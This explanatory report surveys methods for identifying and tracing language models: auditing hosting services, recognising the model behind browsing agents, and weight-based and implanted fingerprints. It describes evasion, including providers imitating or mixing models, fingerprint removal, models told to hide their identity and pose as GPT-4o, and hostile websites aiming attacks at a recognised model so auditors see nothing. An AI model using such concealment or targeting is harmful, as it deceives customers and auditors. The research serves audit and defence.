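The researchers tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses. When all the models tested were already known, LIDAR identified the correct one 91.39% of the time in OpenCode, 96.30% in mini-swe-agent and 98.89% in OpenHands. Model equality testing, adapted to the same task, was correct between 67% and 81% of the time. The researchers tuned LIDAR on OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied it to mini-swe-agent without further tuning, so that result is the best evidence that the method can extend to other harnesses. LIDAR still needed a new set of stored fingerprints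 for each harness.

LIDAR performed worse when some models were unknown. The researchers stored fingerprints of 16 models, used four others to teach LIDAR to recognize unfamiliar models, and kept four more for the final test. LIDAR accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of the fingerprints from known models, but wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from unknown models. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of known models it named correctly and the share of unknown models it rejected, was about 80% in all three harnesses. A program that rejected everything would score 50%.

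LIDAR would fail to confirm the claim of an honest service running a known model about one time in four, so the engineers should repeat the audit before drawing conclusions from one failure. The estimate for unknown models is less certain than the number of test runs suggests, because it rests on only four models. All four came from the same families as known models, which may have made them harder to recognise as new.

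### Which changes should count

AgentProv treats an alarm caused by a system prompt as an error, but a regulator might consider it correct. Suppose a regulator approved a customer-service agent after safety tests, and the operator later replaced its cautious system prompt with a reckless one. The weights would be the same, but the tests would no longer describe the agent customers were using.

Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, designed a fingerprint for this regulator. It identifies a configuration, meaning a model together with its system prompt, sampling settings and degree of compression. They call each configuration an "instance", so any number of running copies with identical settings would count as one, unlike the forty purchasing agents, which are counted separately.

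FLIPS prompts the model for a random series of two symbols, such as zeros and ones or two unrelated words. Models are bad at this because they strongly favour one symbol at most steps. Which symbol they favour at each step depends on the combination of weights, prompt and settings. FLIPS calculates 57 statistics from each series, many of them from a NIST suite for checking random number generators, and a classifier compares them with those of known configurations.

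With 32 requests, FLIPS identified the correct configuration 77% of the time from among 237 configurations of 25 models. LLMmap, which was designed to recognise a model despite changes in its settings, reached at most 33% after being retrained for this task. FLIPS rarely confused one model with another. Most of its errors were between configurations of the same model that differed in system prompt or compression.

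FLIPS did much worse on configurations it had never seen. When about a tenth of the configurations were missing from its records, it flagged 41% of the missing ones as unseen, and only 23% of its "unseen" flags were correct, because a new configuration usually differed from a known one in a single respect. This limits its value to the regulator, since an operator who edits an approved prompt creates that kind of configuration. For now, FLIPS is better at finding which known configuration a service most resembles than at proving that nothing has changed.

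*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is another sensitive test, but it is meant to detect changes to the weights. It looks for prompts whose answers shift most when the weights change slightly, by calculating how strongly the uncertainty in the model's output responds to such changes. It then uses a two-stage test to separate tampering from harmless randomness, such as that caused by a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how varied the answers are. In the best case, RESF detected even minimal fine-tuning with 98.80% accuracy using five of these prompts. Calculating the prompts appears to require the weights, so the method suits a developer checking a host better than a customer checking a closed model.

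The furniture maker has reason to ask both questions. If it wants to know whether it is getting the model it pays for, a test like AgentProv is more suitable, because adding a polite sentence to the prompt isn't cheating. If it wants to know whether the agent it approved last month still behaves the same way, it should not ignore the settings.

Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37% at the resellers. They suspect that the resellers ran the right model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money, though they couldn't confirm this from outside. A customer who checked only the model's identity would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

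### Providers that try to pass the test

The false alarm rates above all come from services that weren't trying to deceive the auditor. Richardeau and colleagues assume an honest operator and compare their fingerprint to a licence plate, which criminals can forge but still identifies most cars. A hosting company with money at stake could make a cheap model imitate the expensive one's fingerprint, or send some of the requests to the expensive model.

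Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether instructions or training could make a cheaper model pass as an expensive one. Instructing the cheaper model to behave like the expensive one did not get it past AgentProv. Training was more effective, since a small model trained to copy a larger one's tool choices passed AgentProv's test on the templates used in its training. However, AgentProv flagged it on 12 new templates. The experiment used only one pair of models, so a more thorough imitation might do better on new templates too.

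Mixing in genuine answers weakens the evidence gradually. If the right model gives half of the answers, the differences in tool shares are halved and the squared distance falls to a quarter. The 0.06 in the example would become 0.015, less than the distance that chance produces on average. In trials with two pairs of OpenAI models, AgentProv still detected both swaps when the genuine model handled 30% of requests, but it missed one at 40% and both at 50%. More samples would help the auditor by reducing the distance that chance produces. The provider also saves less money the more it uses the genuine model.

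Miao and colleagues try to estimate what fraction of requests a provider sends to a substitute model. Their software finds the combination of the advertised model and a known substitute that best explains the service's answers. In simulations, its estimates became more accurate with more requests. The calculation assumes that the provider sends the same fraction of every type of request to the substitute. A provider that recognised the auditor's questions could answer all of them with the genuine model, and the estimate would then miss any substitution in the customer's ordinary traffic.

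This weakness affects every method that relies on a fixed list of questions, especially a published one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping some templates private, scoring them separately and replacing them regularly. The templates look like ordinary requests to use a tool, so a provider would struggle to recognise new ones, and auditors can easily write more. The imitation's failure on new templates supports this advice, but the researchers haven't tested it against a provider that actively adapts. LIDAR's designers tested their method only against attempts to hide the model's name or reformat its final answers, and left deliberate imitation and mixing for later work.

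A provider can change models after passing an audit, so Zhang and colleagues advise customers to repeat short checks daily or every few thousand requests. AgentProv audits cost less than a dollar each, so the furniture maker could easily afford to repeat them this often.

The supplier is in a weaker position. It has no account with the hosting company's service and no control over the purchasing agent's harness, so it can't send the agent 20 templates 50 times each. It could ask the furniture maker for audit results, but it would then have to trust the furniture maker's choice of auditor. Otherwise, it can only observe what the agent does while visiting its website and placing an order.

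## Recognising the model behind an agent from its actions

A web page can record every click, scroll and key press with its time in milliseconds. When the purchasing agent browses the supplier's catalogue, the supplier can therefore study its behaviour without the furniture maker's help. A signed request would give better evidence of who sent the agent, but some operators choose not to sign.

The record reflects both the harness and the model. The harness determines how the agent carries out an action, such as whether it types a product name letter by letter or pastes it, while the model determines which product the agent looks at and when it stops searching. To identify the model behind an order, the supplier has to separate these two influences.

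### Recognising the harness

*FP-Agent* compared seven browsing products with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a purpose-built test website, with 1,000 runs per product. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the products from one another and from the students almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. A classifier that used only browser details, such as screen size and fonts, scored 0.82 because some products ran in browsers with identical details.

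Many of the differences came from small programming choices. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, which isn't the Mac shortcut, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Skyvern entered most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters one by one, a rule the researchers found in its source code. Developers could change such a rule in the next version, so the supplier would have to keep its records up to date.

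In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added details of how each agent's software connects to a website. Their classifier distinguished six agent systems from one another, from people and from traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the six systems (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have told those three apart by their harnesses. A supplier with this classifier could learn which product a customer uses but not necessarily which model, because the customer may have connected the product to any of several.

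### Recognising the model

Models can work differently even when they are equally good at a task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved the same share of problems on a programming benchmark. Opus spent much of the second half of each job running the project's existing tests. Gemini mostly wrote its own tests and turned to the existing ones only at the end.

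Lugoloobi and colleagues at Oxford looked for such habits in a browsing experiment with 14 models. They used 41 measurements of each visit, including the pauses between actions, the positions of clicks and the depth of scrolling. The average F1 score across the models was between 72.6% and 79.4%, depending on the tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite's score was 96%, and the lowest for a single model was 45.4%. Random guessing would score about 7%.

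The results depended heavily on whether the classifier had learned from similar visits. The researchers tested changes of task and website with all 14 models, and changes of harness with six:

| Training data | Number of models | Average F1 on the test visits |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | 14 | 73–79% |
| Different tasks on the same website | 14 | 41–56% |
| Both sets of tasks on that website | 14 | 71–81% |
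| A different website | 14 | 26–30% |
| Same harness | 6 | 80–83% |
| A different harness | 6 | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 74–81% |

A classifier trained on one harness was nearly useless on the other, since guessing among six models would score about 17%. Besides clicking and typing differently, the harnesses give the model different information when it chooses an action: one provides only screenshots, while the other also provides the page's text. Changing the tasks could reduce the score just as much for a single model. The classifier's score for Qwen3.5-27B was above 90% on each of two sets of Wikipedia questions, but below 2% when it was trained on one set and tested on the other.

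To deal with this, the supplier could collect examples on its own website from every combination of model and harness it expects to meet. Training the classifier takes about three seconds, but the researchers needed about three days and $2,890 in model fees to collect their main dataset, which covered a single harness. With 20 models and ten harnesses, the supplier would have 200 combinations to record. Even then, some agents may send different steps of a job to different models, which *Who Is Behind the Harness?* leaves for future work. Its LIDAR test for coding agents assumes one model throughout, and the researchers haven't tested it through an unknown harness.

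Timing was the most informative evidence in the Oxford study, so the classifier may have been partly recognising the servers. The researchers checked this by running three models on two server programs. A classifier trained on visits made with one program scored 83% to 84% on visits made with the other, and still scored 70% to 73% using action features alone. The server software is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. But the researchers didn't vary the hardware or its location, either of which could change an agent's pauses.

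The supplier may also record too few events to identify the model reliably. The average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. An agent that searches for hinges, opens one page and places an order might produce only a few dozen events. The experiment also assumed that the website had already separated agents from human visitors, which made it easier than real use in that respect.

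Models missing from the training data remained a problem, although Seed-2.0-Lite was unusual in scoring below chance (0.5). Most models scored above 0.60, and the best reached 0.84. These scores may be high enough to help a supplier decide which visits to study further.

### Recognising a model by its choices

A service can't reliably identify the model by asking the agent, because models often give the wrong answer. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves ten times each, and only 8% of the answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as GPT-4o-mini every time.

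The method uses multiple-choice questions with several reasonable answers. Asked to pick a colour of the rainbow 20 times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red, while Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. These preferences help to distinguish the models, though they show nothing about ability. The service presents the questions as a verification step, like the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

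The researchers first record how often each known model picks each option. If *p*ₘ,ᵢ(*x*) is the share of times that model *m* picks option *x* on question *i*, the probability that the model would give a particular series of answers is

*p*ₘ,₁(*x*₁) × *p*ₘ,₂(*x*₂) × … × *p*ₘ,ₙ(*x*ₙ).

The service chooses the model that would give the agent's answers with the highest probability. As an invented example, suppose model A picks blue 90% of the time and model B 30%, and on a second question A picks an elephant 60% of the time and B 20%. The probability of picking both blue and an elephant is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. These answers are therefore nine times as likely from A, and further questions can widen the gap quickly.

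With ten questions, the method identified the right model 99.0% of the time on average. Accuracy was lowest for Grok-4.5, at 93.4%, and the method most often confused it with Grok-4.6. Yan and colleagues put these questions to the models directly, but a real service would encounter the models inside agents. They therefore also tested seven models in each of four popular agent programs, using one set of records for all four. Average accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30.

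These results suggest that a model's choices among options depend less on the harness than its browsing habits do, though the harness still has some effect. With ten answers, Claude Sonnet 5 was identified only 67.1% of the time when it ran in OpenClaw, compared with 100% in another program. With 30 answers, accuracy in OpenClaw rose to 96.5%. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

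The method also handled unknown models better than the browsing classifier did. When Yan and colleagues removed five of the 25 models from their records and used 30 questions, they rejected 89.9% of the unknown cases and identified 94.7% of the known ones. A setting that rejected fewer known models caught only 79.7% of the unknown ones. They again tested the models directly, so the figures may be lower for agents with long instructions of their own. The method also depends on cooperation, since an agent that recognised the questions could refuse to answer or give misleading answers.

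### Conversations and corrected mistakes

If the purchasing agent negotiates a price by chat, the supplier can study its replies. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a "detective" model hold ordinary conversations with agents built from six base models and a range of system prompts. A classifier that used word patterns and style identified the base model 98% of the time and distinguished two sizes of the same model with 95% accuracy. This was a closed-set test, so the classifier only had to choose among those six models.

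The researchers then tried to tell whether two conversations came from the same agent, which they define as the same model with the same system prompt. This is closer to what the supplier wants, because the supplier could compare today's conversation with last week's without knowing the model or the prompt. They trained a program on 15 system prompts and tested it on five new ones. The agents in non-matching pairs used the same model with different prompts. Given one conversation with each agent, the program scored a matching pair higher than a non-matching pair 77% of the time. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94%.

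The supplier would have to choose a threshold score for declaring a match. At one threshold, the program found 36.7% of the true matches from a single pair of conversations and wrongly matched 9.5% of the pairs from different agents. With 50 conversations on each side, it found 76.1% and wrongly matched 7.3%. An investigator looking for leads could tolerate those error rates, but a supplier deciding whether to extend credit could not.

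White and colleagues also tried the program on agents they hadn't built. For five airlines' customer-service assistants, they removed names and flight details from the conversations and got a score of 0.87 from single conversations and 0.93 from 50, on the same scale. For suspected scammers on social media, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that the scammers had repeated. Here, "the same agent" meant only the same account. Nobody knew which model or prompt was behind an account, and some of the scammers may have been people.

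An agent's mistakes can also help identify its model. If the supplier's ordering system rejects a badly formatted order, it can record how the agent corrects the mistake. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave agents tasks that tended to cause formatting errors, then recorded the errors and the sequence of repairs the agents tried. They tested GPT-4o, along with five open-weight models that they had told to claim to be GPT-4o and conceal their real identity.

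The method identified the right model 96.0% of the time from 50 tasks and 92.8% from ten. The sequence of repairs mattered most for related models. Using the first error alone, the method did no better than chance at telling the small version of Llama 3 from the large one, but adding the repairs raised its accuracy on that pair to 93%. All six models ran in the same harness with the same tools and retry rules. The supplier doesn't control them in a customer's agent, and a harness that corrected the formatting itself could hide some of the evidence.

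In the same test, a classifier based on writing style was right only 29.6% of the time, far below the 98% that White and colleagues achieved. The two studies used different models, texts and classifiers, so the gap has several possible causes. One likely cause is that the agents in White and colleagues' study weren't trying to pass as another model. Zhao and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about relying on writing style when an operator wants to hide which model an agent uses.

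### A recognisable model is not an authenticated agent

An agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt, but a pattern can still emerge over many actions. Similarly, a loaded die can land on any number, but its bias becomes obvious after a few hundred rolls. Yan and colleagues' method compares how often models pick each option, so it doesn't need the same answer every time. Otsuka and colleagues conclude from the variation in agents' actions that "behavior cannot be used as an identity signal", which is too strong as a claim about models.

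Otsuka and colleagues, however, were writing about authenticating one instance, and the claim is much more convincing there. They point out that one configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. The furniture maker's forty purchasing agents have the same model, prompt and harness. If each has the same probability of making any given choice, then whatever the supplier observes is as likely to come from agent 7 as from agent 8, however long the supplier watches.

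None of these studies tested whether an observer could pick out one instance among many with the same model and configuration. White and colleagues come closest, but their program would count all forty purchasing agents as the same agent. Real instances might become distinguishable as they build up different memories or run on different machines.

Behaviour is also not secret enough to authenticate an agent. A thief who ran the furniture maker's open-weight model in the same harness, with similar instructions, would probably produce a similar record of clicks and choices, but couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key.

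The supplier can still use behaviour alongside a credential. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, recommends combining the two because neither is enough alone. For example, a connection to a model service shows that a program uses a model, but not whether it is an agent or just a chat window. The supplier could use the key to establish which customer is ordering, and call the furniture maker if browsing habits suddenly changed, though the cause might be a routine upgrade.

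### When the model is rare

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 agents visit the supplier's website and 100 of them run model X, which has a known security flaw. The supplier's test correctly flags 96% of the agents running X and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, giving 96 correct flags and about 50 false ones (0.5% of 9,900). About 66% of the 146 flagged agents therefore run model X, and the rest belong to customers who use other models.

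The same test can be very reliable or almost useless, depending on how common the model is:

| Agents running model X, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 960 | 45 | 96% |
| 100 | 96 | about 50 | 66% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 50 | 16% |

Published scores can hide this effect because researchers usually test each model equally often. In the Oxford study, each of the 14 models accounted for about 7% of the visits, whereas model X accounts for 1% in the main example.

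The example also uses favourable accuracy figures for the test. If a model in the Oxford study had an F1 of 79%, with as many false matches as missed ones, the classifier would catch 79% of that model's visits and wrongly flag about 1.6% of other visits. In the supplier's case, this would mean 79 correct flags and about 160 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

Collecting more evidence on each agent reduces chance errors. In Yan and colleagues' test, the method attributed 6.0% of Grok-4.5's results to Grok-4.6 with ten questions, but only 0.2% with 21. However, the supplier may flag a model on every visit if it closely resembles X and is missing from the records.

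### The cost to the people using agents

Fingerprinting can take place without the model developer's consent or knowledge. In the Oxford study, the website only recorded what visitors did, so an agent had no direct way to notice. Yan and colleagues' method involves questioning the agent, but none of the agents they tested refused to answer. When the researchers supplied the service as an add-on, the agents answered without asking their users for approval.

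Anyone who identifies the model can also use that knowledge against the user. Models differ in which malicious instructions they follow, and Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile website could choose an attack known to work on the visiting model and show the harmful page only to that model. An auditor using a different model would then see nothing wrong. They also describe a website that serves pages meant to make an expensive model reason at length, increasing the user's bill. Yan and colleagues share this concern and treat the identifying service as the attacker in their analysis.

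White and colleagues warn that someone's personalised assistant may have such unusual instructions that its conversations help to identify that person as well as the model. They recommend that investigators use their method only on public commercial services and suspected large-scale abuse, record a reason for each use, and stop if an agent's replies contain private information. A website that wanted to track its visitors could ignore these recommendations.

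Websites have legitimate reasons to recognise agents. A shop might want to limit automated bulk buying, or warn customers whose agents run a model with a serious flaw. The classifier in *FP-Agent* detected all seven browsing products, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one, but the classifier had the advantage of being trained on those same products. An operator can choose to identify itself with a signature, but this doesn't prevent the website from also studying the agent's clicks.

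Users can't easily stop their agents from being recognised. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two ways of making agents less distinctive, and both worked only until the classifier was retrained on the altered behaviour. In one experiment with four models, the classifier's average F1 fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining. The furniture maker could switch its agent to another model or harness, but a website that collected examples of the new combination could learn to recognise that too.

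## Tracing a fine-tuned or copied model to its source

Fine-tuning a model changes its weight hash and may change its behaviour, but the original developer may still want to know whether the new model derives from theirs. The original model's licence might forbid some commercial uses, or a competitor might have renamed the model and claimed to have trained it from scratch. A *lineage fingerprint* is meant to persist through fine-tuning, so that someone can trace a derived model to its source.

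*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which surveys and compares these methods, counts a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's learned weights. This covers exact copies, fine-tuned and compressed versions, and *merges*, which combine the weights of two or more models. It doesn't cover a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because that model inherits none of the weights.

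### Found and implanted fingerprints

An auditor can look for a fingerprint that a finished model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or answers. The owner can also implant one before release by training the model to give predetermined responses to secret prompts. Shao and colleagues call the implanted kind a watermark, but most inventors of these methods call it a fingerprint. Unlike watermarks that mark every output, it appears only when someone sends the right prompt.

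| Evidence | What the owner must do before release | What the auditor needs from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Nothing | The weight files |
| Similar internal activity | Nothing | The weight files and a computer that can run them |
| Characteristic answers | Nothing | Answers to prompts, sometimes with the probability of each word |
| Agreed responses to secret prompts | Train the model to give them | Answers to prompts |

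An owner can't add an implanted fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded, so tracing older models depends on the other kinds of evidence. If a competitor publishes the suspected model's weights, anyone can compare them with the original's, but if it only sells access, the auditor has to rely on the model's answers.

### Comparing weights and internal activity

Models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they answer many questions alike. Fine-tuning usually starts from the existing weights and changes them much less than the original training did, so the fine-tuned model's weights still resemble those of its source.

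The Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF) method compares two models' attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate the words of a text to one another. It calculates how widely the numbers in these matrices vary in each layer, then checks whether the two models' values rise and fall together from layer to layer. In an invented example, the values for four layers are 2, 4, 3 and 5 in the original and 2.1, 4.0, 3.1 and 5.0 in the suspect. Their correlation is above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model with values of 4, 3, 5 and 2.5 would have a correlation of about −0.76 with the original. Real models have many more layers, which makes a close match by chance less likely.

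HuRef combines several of a model's weight matrices so that the result stays the same even if someone has rearranged the weights. REEF uses internal activity instead. The auditor runs the same texts through both models, records the activity inside each, and compares which texts produce similar activity within each model.

### Which fingerprints survive later changes

Researchers had tested these methods on different models under different conditions, so Shao and colleagues built a common benchmark, LeaFBench. It contains 149 model instances from 7 base models and covers 13 ways of modifying a base model. These include methods that alter the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, and methods that leave the weights alone, such as system prompts and *retrieval*, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

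The researchers paired 13 source models with all 149 instances and used each method to determine whether the second model in a pair derived from the first. Most of the scores below are AUC values, the probability that a method rates a true descendant as more similar to the source than an unrelated model is. A perfect method scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the share of descendants, across all types of change, that each method found when its threshold allowed false matches with 1% of unrelated models.

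| Method | Evidence | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | General system prompt | Retrieval | Descendants found at 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | – | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | – | 94% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.84 | 0.85 | – | – | 63% |
| Gradient | How the weights would respond to small disturbances | 0.73 | 0.75 | – | – | 37% |
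| TRAP | Answers | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Model equality testing | Answers | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Sentence embeddings | Answers | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 28% |

The dashes mark methods that examine the model directly. An auditor who has the weights can test the model without the operator's system prompt or documents.

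Comparing weights traced models to their source almost perfectly after every kind of change, including merging. Methods based on answers worked moderately well with system prompts and retrieval but did little better than guessing after fine-tuning. Model equality testing can catch a dishonest hosting company because it detects small differences between two sets of answers. It is less suited to tracing fine-tuned models, because they also differ from their source and the test has trouble distinguishing them from unrelated models.

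Answers were even less useful when the source was a *base model*, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. TRAP searches for prompts that make the source model give a chosen answer, then tries them on the suspect. It scored 0.89 with the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B as the source, but 0.50 with the base version. Shao and colleagues think this is probably because base models give more varied answers.

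TRAP also had the highest overall AUC of the four answer-based methods, at 0.71, but it found the fewest descendants at the strict threshold. The strict-threshold result matters more for a developer about to accuse a competitor of copying. TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds on a group of four models, while PDF and REEF each took less than 50.

The largest base model in LeaFBench had 14 billion parameters, which is small for a model that runs agents today. Even so, fingerprinting from weights worked so much better than fingerprinting from answers that a developer with access to a suspect model's weights would have little reason to start with its answers.

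### A better result from answers

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for tracing models by their answers. The method combines two comparisons between the source model and the suspect model. In the first, the auditor sends both models prompts about safety, common sense and mathematics. A small neural network trained on known families of models then turns each response into a list of numbers that should be similar for related models. In the second, both models answer multiple-choice questions from subjects such as law, physics and economics, and the auditor counts how often their choices differ.

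The second comparison counts shared wrong answers as evidence just as much as shared right ones. Suppose the suspect disagrees with the original on 40 of 280 questions, while unrelated models disagree with the original on about 150 (these figures are invented). That would suggest the suspect was derived from the original. Fine-tuning on furniture orders would probably leave most of the model's answers about law and physics unchanged.

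The researchers tested the method on 32 suspect models, most of them fine-tuned or compressed versions that companies and individuals had published. For each of four protected models, the AUC was at least 0.99. The main version uses the probability of each word, which many services don't reveal. Without the probabilities, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1, stayed at 1.00 for Qwen, and rose from 0.99 to 1.00 for Mistral.

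These scores look far better than those in LeaFBench, but Shao and colleagues didn't include DuFFin in their tests, and Yan and colleagues tested it under easier conditions, without added system prompts or retrieval. Yan and colleagues also had at most 27 unrelated models for any one protected model. That is too few to show whether the method would meet the 1% standard, because a single false match would have been a rate of almost 4%.

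They also report that DuFFin recognised R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B, and describe this as resistance to *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's answers. But Qwen was the student. DeepSeek started from Qwen's weights and trained them on answers from its own R1 model, the teacher. The result shows that the starting model's fingerprint survived this training, not that DuFFin could trace a model to its teacher.

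### Secret prompts bound by a hash

Implanted fingerprints can give clearer evidence because the owner chooses the prompts and responses. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early example, trained a model to give a set response to secret prompts and found that the response persisted after extensive fine-tuning. But a simple scheme like this leaves room for doubt, because anyone could ask a model a few odd questions, record its replies, and later claim to have implanted them.

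Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, address this problem by taking away the owner's freedom to choose the responses. The owner writes a set of questions, *Q*, and a list of 256 possible responses, *R*, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function then selects the response to each question *q*:

position in the list = Hash(*q*, *Q*, *R*) mod 256.

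The "mod 256" converts the hash into one of 256 positions. The owner trains the model to give the selected responses. To prove a claim later, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can then recalculate the required responses and ask the suspect model the questions.

Each required response is calculated from the whole set of questions, so changing one question changes all the required responses. A false claimant therefore can't adjust one question at a time until the required responses match the model's actual responses. The probability of guessing ten responses correctly is at most (1/256)¹⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion.

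The actual test is more lenient, because it must allow for fingerprints lost in fine-tuning. A claim succeeds if the model gives at least two of the ten required responses. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of giving any one of them, which makes the false match rate about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000. That rate holds only if the claimant fixed the questions before seeing the suspect model's answers, so a dated record of the questions would strengthen any claim.

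The fingerprints persisted well in tests. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B on general instructions, medical conversations or both, then added various system prompts. For each combination, they calculated how many trials an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two correct responses. The number was between 1 and 35 in 47 of the 48 combinations and 270 in the other. They would have considered a fingerprint lost if it needed more than 1,000 trials. Quantisation to 8 bits reduced the probability of the required responses by less than 2.5%.

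System prompts were a bigger problem at first. If an operator told the model to talk like a pirate, for example, the fingerprints failed completely. To fix this, the researchers included many different system prompts in the fingerprint training. Questions made of random tokens then worked more than 99% of the time under every system prompt tested, and natural-sounding questions worked 82.8% of the time on average. But random questions are easier for an operator to notice and block. The older instructional scheme worked less than 4% of the time when a system prompt asked the model to be courteous.

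### Thousands of fingerprints in one model

An owner who uses secret prompts to prove that a model came from theirs reveals those prompts in the process. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that owners should treat each fingerprint as used up after one test, so they need many.

Training a model to give thousands of arbitrary responses would damage it, so the scheme picks responses that are unusual but sensible. For example, a fingerprinted model might say "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. The software ranks the model's possible next words by probability, sets aside the most likely ones until they account for 80% of the total, and picks at random from the next three. Because the chosen word was already a plausible choice, training the model to prefer it changes the model less than training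 it to give an arbitrary response.

Researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes allowed, without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. In a version with 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% still worked after fine-tuning.

The disadvantage of sensible responses is that unrelated models may give them too. The researchers therefore allow for an unrelated model giving each one up to a third of the time. If the owner tests *M* fingerprints and claims the model when more than *m* of them match, the false match rate is at most

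exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²).

With 10 fingerprints and a threshold of 6, this limit is about 24%, which is useless as proof. With 100 fingerprints and a threshold of 60, it is less than one in a million. Chain & Hash needs far fewer questions because its required responses are much less likely to occur by chance.

With so many fingerprints, an owner can also give each licensed company a copy with its own set. If an unauthorised service responds to the prompts from one company's set, the owner knows whose copy it came from. Companies might pool their copies to hide the differences, so Nasery and colleagues assign each fingerprint to a random selection of copies. In simulations with 2,048 copies, the owner almost always identified at least one of three cooperating companies when each copy had about 500 fingerprints.

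More recent schemes are also designed to make fingerprints both secret and persistent. *DNF* (2026), for example, reports that its fingerprints are hard to detect and fairly resistant to fine-tuning and merging.

### Deliberate removal and false claims

Operators who try to hide a model's origin can weaken the evidence considerably. In tests of such attempts, DuFFin's AUC fell to 0.90 for two of three model families, and the share of Chain & Hash fingerprints detected fell from 99% to as little as 20%. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues found that detection fell to 0% for earlier schemes that implant fingerprints.

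The opposite problem arises when someone claims another developer's model as their own. Xiong and colleagues object that found fingerprints offer no protection against this, since anyone who can use a model can collect its characteristic answers and present them as their own evidence. The objection is sound for proving who owns a model but has less force for showing that two models are related, because a match is real whoever measures it. The original developer can then use publication dates to show which model came first.

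Tracing a model by implanted fingerprints also requires dates. Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprinted model, and a consultancy fine-tunes it for furniture makers, adds its own fingerprints, and sells it. A furniture maker's copy now passes both companies' tests. Russinovich and colleagues would determine which company's model came first by testing each company's model for the other's fingerprints. The developer's fingerprints should appear in the consultancy's model, but the consultancy's fingerprints can't appear in a model published before the consultancy started work.

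Xiong and colleagues instead propose using a registration authority and a judge. Before release, the authority gives the owner a secret key and chooses some test texts. A separate program uses the key to scramble the texts, and the owner trains the model to recover them. In a dispute, the judge sends scrambled texts to the suspect service and compares its replies with the originals. Only an owner whose model was trained with the right key can pass. The key stays outside the model, so someone who copies the weights doesn't get it. The method worked every time on 12 models, including under attacks that defeated the earlier schemes. It requires much less trust in the claimant, but it assumes that the authority and the judge are both honest.

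### The claim that a model came from Qwen-2.5

Weight comparisons have already led to public accusations. Shao and colleagues mention a Stanford student group that reportedly plagiarised the MiniCPM model. They also mention a more contested case, in which two 2025 studies suggested that a well-known open model had been built on Qwen-2.5. The open model was a *mixture of experts*, a design that contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each word.

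One of the studies introduced PDF, and the other introduced MDIR, which looks for a mathematical transformation that would turn one model's weight matrices into the other's. MDIR also calculates a p-value, the probability of finding such a close match if the models were unrelated. MDIR's evidence complements PDF's because a precise transformation between two sets of weights would be much harder to explain as coincidence than similar variation across layers, which could conceivably result from similar designs and training methods.

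On LeaFBench, PDF ranked every descendant of Qwen-2.5 above the unrelated models, which gives the accusation some support. But none of the benchmark's base models is a mixture of experts. Converting an ordinary model into one restructures it more than the fine-tuning and merging that Shao and colleagues tested, so PDF's accuracy is less certain for such conversions.

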